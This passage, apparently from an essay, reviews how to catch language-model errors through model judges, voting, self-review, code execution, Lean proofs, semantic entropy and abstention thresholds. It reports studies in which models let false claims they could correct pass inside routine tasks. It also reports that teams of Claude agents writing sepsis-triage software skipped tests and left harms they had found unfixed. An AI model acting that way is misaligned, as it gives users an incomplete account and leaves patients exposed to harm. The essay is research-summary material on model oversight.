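where p₁ and p₂ are their rates of accepting false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each accepts 20 percent of false claims, independent models would both accept 4 percent. A correlation of 0.36 raises that to 9.8 percent, and a correlation of 0.26 gives 8.2 percent. Those were the average correlations that Gorbett and colleagues measured within and across model families with one method of reading the models' internal activity. The measured rate of joint acceptance fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another method it rose slightly. In the formula, halving each model's error rate at a correlation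 of 0.36 would bring the figure down to 4.2 percent, so a more accurate judge is usually worth more than a less closely related one.

Adding judges runs into diminishing returns. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A standard formula converts k judges with an average error correlation φ into a number of independent ones:

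k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more similar judges could never raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge and about 94 percent expected from independent judges. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Kohli's answer key was the majority view of 100 people, and many of the items were ambiguous, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements.

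*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern on legal questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) shows that if every model is wrong on a share β of the questions, no method that selects among their answers can be right on more than 1 − β. Across 67 models, β was close to zero on multiple-choice questions but not when the models had to write their own answers. The Colombian law questions were multiple-choice, so some of the correct answers behind the 98.4 percent may have been lucky guesses.

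Voting still helps somewhat. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5 percent individually and the panel scored 4.5 points higher, so voting is useful to someone who doesn't know which judge is best. The gain is far smaller than the 17-fold reduction in failures that Knight and Leveson found when three programs voted. Their programs rarely failed, whereas Kohli's judges were each wrong on about a third of the items, and often on the same ones.

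### Models as reviewers

A model that reviews its own work is an even less independent checker. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), models solved problems in worlds with altered laws, such as one where force equals mass times velocity, and then reviewed their solutions. They missed errors in 22 of the 30 trials that contained at least one error. The sample is small, but the result fits the research summarised in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), in which models corrected themselves poorly without outside feedback. One study it cites found that stronger models corrected a smaller share of their own errors than weaker models did, because the stronger models' errors were harder to correct.

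A reviewer may also fail to mention an error that it could identify. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) tested eight models on false claims that they corrected when the claims stood alone. When the same claims appeared inside a routine task, the models let them pass in 19 to 90 percent of cases. A reviewer will therefore probably catch more errors if it is asked about each claim directly than if it is asked to polish or summarise the text.

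Mutual review can fail for another reason when several agents share the work. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had a manager and eight programmers, all copies of one Claude model, write software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The software had to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. The researchers chose these targets so that no program could meet both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the percentage of cases caught was 59 points lower for the team's software than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 5 points or less for two less capable models.

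Srinivasan and colleagues tried review by the manager, by fellow programmers and by separate reviewers, with both ordinary and safety-focused instructions. None of these closed the gap between teams and single agents. A group chat partly helped two of the models. The researchers attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and when they found harm, they more often left it alone because it lay outside their assigned part. Differences in testing, finding and fixing problems accounted for 84 percent of the gap.

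The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. It worked less consistently on a second programming task, a news recommender, where Mythos Preview's gap was only 3 points to begin with. The study covers only Claude models, and it measures how they weighed safety against cost, not how often they stated falsehoods. But it shows that a reviewer able to find an error may never run the test that would reveal it, a problem the correlation figures don't measure.

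### Checks that fail for different reasons

The squat switches on Amazon's older drones were valuable because rain that misled the lidar would not press them in. Running a model's code is a comparable check. Fan and colleagues give an example of a hallucinated line that imports "dataframe" from NumPy, a Python library that contains nothing of that name. Another model might rate the line as plausible, but running it produces an error.

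Tests can also be wrong, but usually for other reasons, such as a missing file or a badly chosen example. They lose some of this independence when the same model writes both the program and its tests, because it may misread the task the same way twice. Similarly, Ron and colleagues' coding agents failed together because they all received the same ambiguous specification. Tests also check only some inputs, so a program can pass them all and still fail on another input.

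Checking for logical contradictions takes fewer resources and needs no answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. Depending on the dataset and the model pair, these contradictions revealed 30 to 78 percent of the false claims that two models both accepted in their written answers. The check misses errors when a model consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, much as the older lidar checks missed a phantom in a mirror because it behaved like a solid object.

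In the proof checker Lean, an author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules. The result doesn't depend on how confident the author was, or on whether the author was a person or a model.

A recent example concerns 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to n variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that solving it must take time that grows exponentially with n. OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation in October 2026. According to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, it came with a machine-checked Lean proof. Because Lean has checked every step, people can accept the proof without trusting the model.

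Lean checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement expresses what mathematicians meant. If the definitions had allowed a different algorithm for every value of n, or had counted a slow operation as a single step, a flawless proof might have established something much weaker. People still have to read the statement and its definitions, which is usually far less work than checking the proof. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also has further support. Fortnow reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a separate refutation, whose core algorithm an internal Claude model found without human input.

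Redundancy carries over best where developers can add a check that works differently from the model. Mathematics and programming have such checks, and they can be far more reliable than any available to a car. For a biography or a summary of a court case, the closest substitute is the original source.

### Semantic entropy and stated confidence

Token probabilities are a poor guide to a language model's confidence because they apply to wordings, not facts. Semantic entropy avoids this by measuring how much the meaning of the answers varies. *OpenHalDet* (2026) describes the procedure:

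1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A second model checks whether each answer implies the other, and two answers belong together only if the implication holds in both directions. "In March 1932" implies "in 1932", but not the reverse, so these would form separate groups.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group to get its share p. If the probabilities are unavailable, count the answers instead.
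4. Calculate H = −Σ p ln p over all the groups.

Suppose a model is asked ten times what year a bridge opened. Six answers mean 1932, three mean 1934 and one means 1928. If each answer has equal weight, the entropy is H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. H would be 0 if all ten answers meant 1932, however they were worded, and 2.30 if they named ten different years. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave have an entropy of 1.10, the maximum for three answers.

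In 2024 Farquhar and colleagues showed that high semantic entropy can reveal some hallucinations, including on questions unlike those used to develop the method. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies these as confabulations, false answers that are arbitrary and so tend to change between attempts. Later tests have been less favourable. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone had an AUC of 0.595 in separating hallucinations from correct answers, barely better than guessing. A combination of 31 signals reached 0.825 in its best run, but its developers ran the comparison on their own benchmark, so the result may overstate its advantage.

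The method also multiplies the computation needed for every answer. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a way to get the same performance with 41 percent fewer generated answers on average. Other researchers have trained small programs to estimate semantic entropy from the model's internal activity, which avoids most of the repeated generation.

Long answers need a separate score for each claim. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a per-claim entropy method that generates 25 new answers, checks whether each one supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither, and computes the entropy from the sizes of those three groups. The entropy is zero whether all 25 answers support the claim or all 25 contradict it, so software that uses this score should also check which group the answers fall into.

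The most serious weakness of semantic entropy is that it misses errors the model repeats. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's standard answer and 15 random ones all have the same wrong meaning. The semantic entropy of these answers is zero, as it is for a fact the model reliably gets right. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) notes the same weakness in an older method that compares repeated answers. Self-consistent errors are the language-model version of the phantom that scores 0.95 each time a truck passes the same overpass. They can be common on hard questions. In Ding's data, GPT-4.1 was consistently wrong on 28 percent of the GPQA questions for every participant who tried them.

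Asking a model to state its confidence does not solve this. Ding compared three signals on 50 of the science questions, using GPT-4.1-mini. The correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement among repeated answers, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability the model assigned to its answer being true. The sample is too small to rank them, but all three are weak. Averaging them cut the calibration error from 30 percent for agreement alone to 13 percent, but did not rank right answers above wrong ones any more reliably. Rescaling a detector's scores had the same limitation.

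A model's internal activity may contain more information than its answers. Yang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activity of three models just after the code tool had returned a result. The classifiers distinguished true results from false ones almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.99 or higher, even when the model went on to use the false one. The researchers had altered the false results artificially, which may have made them easy to recognise. Gorbett and colleagues tried the harder task of finding false claims that two models both accepted. Their best classifier reached an AUC of 0.82 on familiar kinds of claims, but only 0.64–0.66 on new ones. Tests for unfamiliar input in detectors also depend on their training examples. Uncertainty estimates therefore work in generative models much as they do in detectors, exposing unstable errors but missing stable ones.

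### Declining to answer

The break-even formula for braking applies directly to abstention, but it needs a usable probability, and current models often answer when they should not. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models on 20 datasets that included questions with unknown answers, missing information or false premises. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Training models to reason step by step made abstention 24 percent worse on average, and it did harm even in mathematics and science, the subjects such training focuses on.

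A confidence threshold cannot catch every unanswerable question. If someone asks why a treaty failed when it actually succeeded, a model might give the same explanation every time. That consistency would look like confidence, although the right response is to reject the premise. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models' internal activity indicated whether a problem was solvable, but the models still failed to abstain. Training could therefore improve abstention without giving the models new knowledge.

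Newer results are more mixed. Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about invented artworks and research papers, and about real but obscure ones. The models abstained more readily on the invented items and hallucinated more about the obscure ones. The researchers suspect that a model has learned just enough about an obscure paper to make a guess worthwhile. Reasoning made GPT-5.2 abstain more but made DeepSeek's models abstain less, so reasoning does not always cause the harm that Kirichenko and colleagues found.

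Even a well-behaved model has to withhold some correct answers. Ding's figures make it possible to estimate how many. Suppose a system answers a GPQA question only if at least 80 percent of the repeated answers agree. Out of 100 questions, the results would be roughly as follows:

| Model | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
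| GPT-4.1-mini, reasoning step by step | 42 | 17 | 16 | 25 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, answering directly | 40 | 22 | 12 | 26 |
| GPT-4.1, answering directly | 40 | 37 | 8 | 15 |

For GPT-4.1-mini with step-by-step reasoning, the rule withholds 25 wrong answers but also 16 right ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about two-thirds as much harm as a right answer does good. But 17 of the 59 answers the model still gives are wrong, which would be unacceptable for medical advice. A stricter rule would withhold more right answers, and for GPT-4.1 it could not remove the many errors that nearly all the repeated answers share.

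Scoring rules can encourage developers to make this trade. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced the test behind Artificial Analysis' net scores, which penalise wrong answers but not abstention, as Kalai and colleagues recommend. The separate hallucination rate is easier to exploit. In one of Artificial Analysis' 2026 rankings, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1 percent. With about one billion parameters, it can store far fewer facts than the leading models, so it presumably achieved that rate by declining most questions.

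The right size for the penalty depends on how the model is used. A one-point penalty, which sets the threshold at 50 percent, may suit a pub quiz, but a pharmacist checking a dose might want a threshold of at least 99 percent, which requires a penalty of at least 99 points. Developers would therefore have to let the user or the application set the threshold. A 99 percent threshold would protect the pharmacist only if the model's confidence were well calibrated at that level, and testing this requires many hundreds of questions that the model answers with that much confidence.
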